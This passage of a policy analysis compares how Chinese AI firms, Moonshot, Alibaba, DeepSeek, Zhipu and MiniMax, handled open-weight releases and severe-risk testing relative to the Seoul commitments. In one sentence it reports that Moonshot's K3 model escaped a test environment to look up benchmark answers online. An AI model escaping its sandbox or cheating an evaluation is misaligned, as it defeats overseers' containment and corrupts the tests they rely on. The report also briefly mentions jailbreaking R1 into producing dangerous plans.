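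Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. The three-month comparison is in effect a relative threshold, which rises whenever closed models improve. Several signatories use similar reasoning about marginal risk in their frameworks. It is unclear whether the version without the cuts would have failed Moonshot's standard. If it would have passed, Moonshot did more than its own rule required.

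Moonshot has better evidence than most signatories, because it trained a second version of its model without the change that reduced security skill and published both versions' scores. Nobody has published such a comparison for Ergo, Gemma or Nemotron. Someone could still retrain a downloaded copy of Moonshot's model on public security material, and Moonshot isn't known to have tested how much of the lost skill that would restore.

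Signing can't explain any of this. The Chinese government's proposed export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, are a plausible cause only if Moonshot knew in advance what regulators were planning. Baptista dates the proposal to the week before the launch, and Moonshot must have removed the data earlier, before or during training.

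Moonshot also had good reason to protect its reputation by showing that it takes hacking seriously. Constantin reports that the White House accused the company in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that its K3 model drew scrutiny in August after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot may also have been worried about what the model could do.

### The wait before the weights

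Moonshot published the weights twelve days after it launched the model. The delay probably wasn't a safety step to let the company watch how people used the hosted model before making the release permanent. Moonshot had already removed the data and run the hacking test by the launch, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the deadline for the weights that same day.

Moonshot AI had followed almost the same schedule with K3, which it launched on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. It isn't known to have reduced K3's hacking ability during that time, so the delay before releasing weights looks routine. Being the only host for a short period brings in paying users, and the delay gives other companies time to prepare. When the K3.1 Pro weights came out, Huawei announced support for running the model on its chips, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro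 model weights* (2026).

Even a routine gap before the weights are released can be useful for safety. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the British and American government testing institutes examined K3 while its weights were still private. If they had found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3's cyber capabilities were far behind those of leading models in the British test. However, there is no sign that Moonshot had made the release depend on the result.

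### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba made Qwen4-Max generally available through its cloud service on 16 November 2026 (TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026)), but did not publish the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagship models, whose weights Alibaba had released.

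Alibaba isn't known to have given a reason. It announced safeguards against dangerous uses, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026), but a company can add safeguards to a hosted model without considering an open release.

Commercial strategy is the more likely reason Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights. Alibaba sells computing, and customers who download a model can run it on someone else's servers. Qwen4-Max was also worth protecting because it scored near the top of coding benchmarks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026)). The company plans to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a Chinese business news item. Alibaba did the same in 2025, when it sold access to Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max without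 releasing their weights but gave away many smaller models.

The draft export controls could have given Alibaba a legal reason for caution, because publishing weights makes them available abroad. But Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the same draft was pending, less than two weeks before Qwen4-Max came out.

Alibaba did not sign at Seoul, but after a long record of open releases it announced new safeguards and kept its strongest model private. If it had signed, the launch would have been easy to misread as an effect of the commitments. Much of the case that Meta had a safety motive for its closed launch of Muse Spark in April rests on the same pattern. The case for Meta is stronger in one respect, because Meta published a test result above its own threshold, while Alibaba has published neither a threshold nor a result.

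### What DeepSeek has published about its tests

DeepSeek has kept publishing weights and isn't known to have withheld or altered a model over severe risks. Its fullest public account of safety testing is in its paper on R1, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the weights were released.

For that paper, DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house sets of harmful requests, in many languages and with attempts to trick the model. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and said an external filtering system improved it considerably. DeepSeek also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It added that anyone can fine-tune a public model to weaken its protections.

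DeepSeek was candid about the weakness of open weights, but it mostly measured how often R1 gave harmful answers. It did not measure how much the model would help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, which a threshold for severe risk would require. The *South China Morning Post* reported in the same month, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek also tested its models privately for risks such as self-replication and offensive hacking. DeepSeek hasn't published those results.

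The British institute AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It gave them short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks to carry out on simulated networks. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had not, but in both cases a government had to supply the public hacking tests. AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 only after its weights were public, when a bad result could no longer prevent the release.

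### China's own industry commitments

Some of these companies made a different promise, so they are not a clean comparison group. In December 2024, seven months after Seoul, the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed trade body, published AI safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Whether Moonshot signed is less clear.

The companies promised to set up teams responsible for safety, test their models for risks, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and can't do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems. Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments. But the Chinese text leaves out the parts of those commitments most likely to stop a weight release, which are setting thresholds in advance and promising to withhold a model whose risks the company can't reduce.

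Comparing Zhipu with DeepSeek can show whether the Seoul commitments added anything to the Chinese ones, but not whether such promises work in general, because both companies had made some commitment. If the Chinese commitments made DeepSeek and Alibaba more careful, the gap between them and Zhipu would be smaller, and the Seoul commitments would look less effective than they were.

This problem may be small in practice, because there is little sign that the Chinese commitments changed any weight release either. DeepSeek published R1 less than a month after the commitments, which is too soon for a fair test, but its later releases show no obvious change.

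### How the Chinese signatories compare

The table covers general-purpose models up to early December 2026. "None known" means there is no public record, though the company may have acted in private.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published thresholds | Published tests for severe risks | Weights withheld or altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes, May 2024 | None for its own models | None known | Best GLM-4 model withheld in 2024, no safety reason known |
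| MiniMax | Yes, by February 2025 | None | None known | None known |
| Moonshot | No | A relative rule for hacking, but no framework | Hacking, with and without the data cuts | K3.1 Pro altered to reduce hacking skill |
| Alibaba | No | None known | None known | Qwen4-Max withheld, no safety reason known |
| DeepSeek | No | None known | General safety tests only | None known |

The signatories did not do better on any of the three points. Moonshot, which had not signed, is the only one of the five companies known to have altered a model because of a severe risk. Zhipu and Alibaba each held back a leading model, apparently for business reasons.

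With five companies, though, this pattern could easily be chance. If signing made no difference and exactly one of the five was going to alter a model, there was a 60% chance that it would be one of the three non-signatories. That chance would fall to 33% if signing made a company three times as likely to be the one. Moonshot's decision is therefore 1.8 times as likely if signing has no effect than if it has that large an effect, which is slight evidence against a large effect and even weaker evidence against a small one.

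The comparison is better evidence about Zhipu and MiniMax than about signatories in general, because neither company published a framework. A company that wrote one after Seoul, such as Amazon, might differ more from its non-signing rivals.

Thinking Machines, a US company founded in 2025, offers a rough comparison among the companies that did not sign. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends widening access in stages and choosing, at each stage, the most open option that the evidence supports. A model it holds back may become safe to publish as defences improve. For its Inkling models, the company mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also wrote that staying behind the most dangerous models was important but not sufficient, which makes its approach stricter on paper than Moonshot's rule.

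### What the comparison can't separate

Companies chose whether to sign, so those that signed may already have differed from those that did not. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories, may have joined because it wanted foreign customers or was already more interested in international safety work. Either reason would make its behavior a poor guide to what Alibaba or DeepSeek would have done if they had signed. Alibaba also differs from the other four in running a large cloud business, so it has more to gain from keeping its best model on its own servers.

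Differences in laws and markets also make it harder to compare companies across countries. China's rules on what a public chatbot may say give the Chinese companies more reason to test for offensive or illegal content than for weapons knowledge. American restrictions on chips limit how many customers these companies can serve directly, which may make releasing weights more attractive. Meta and Amazon are subject to California's safety-framework law. If a Chinese company publishes fewer severe-risk tests than an American signatory, any of these differences could be the reason.

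Imitation is harder to account for because it can hide a real effect. If signing led some companies to test open models more carefully and Moonshot then copied them, signatories and non-signatories would look alike even though signing had mattered.

Moonshot may have copied OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss. Its staff had good reason to read that work, which used Moonshot's own Kimi K2 as a comparison, and Moonshot's rule about not extending the frontier resembles it. But OpenAI would probably have run the tests without signing the Seoul commitments, so even if Moonshot did copy them, its decision would not be an indirect effect of Seoul.
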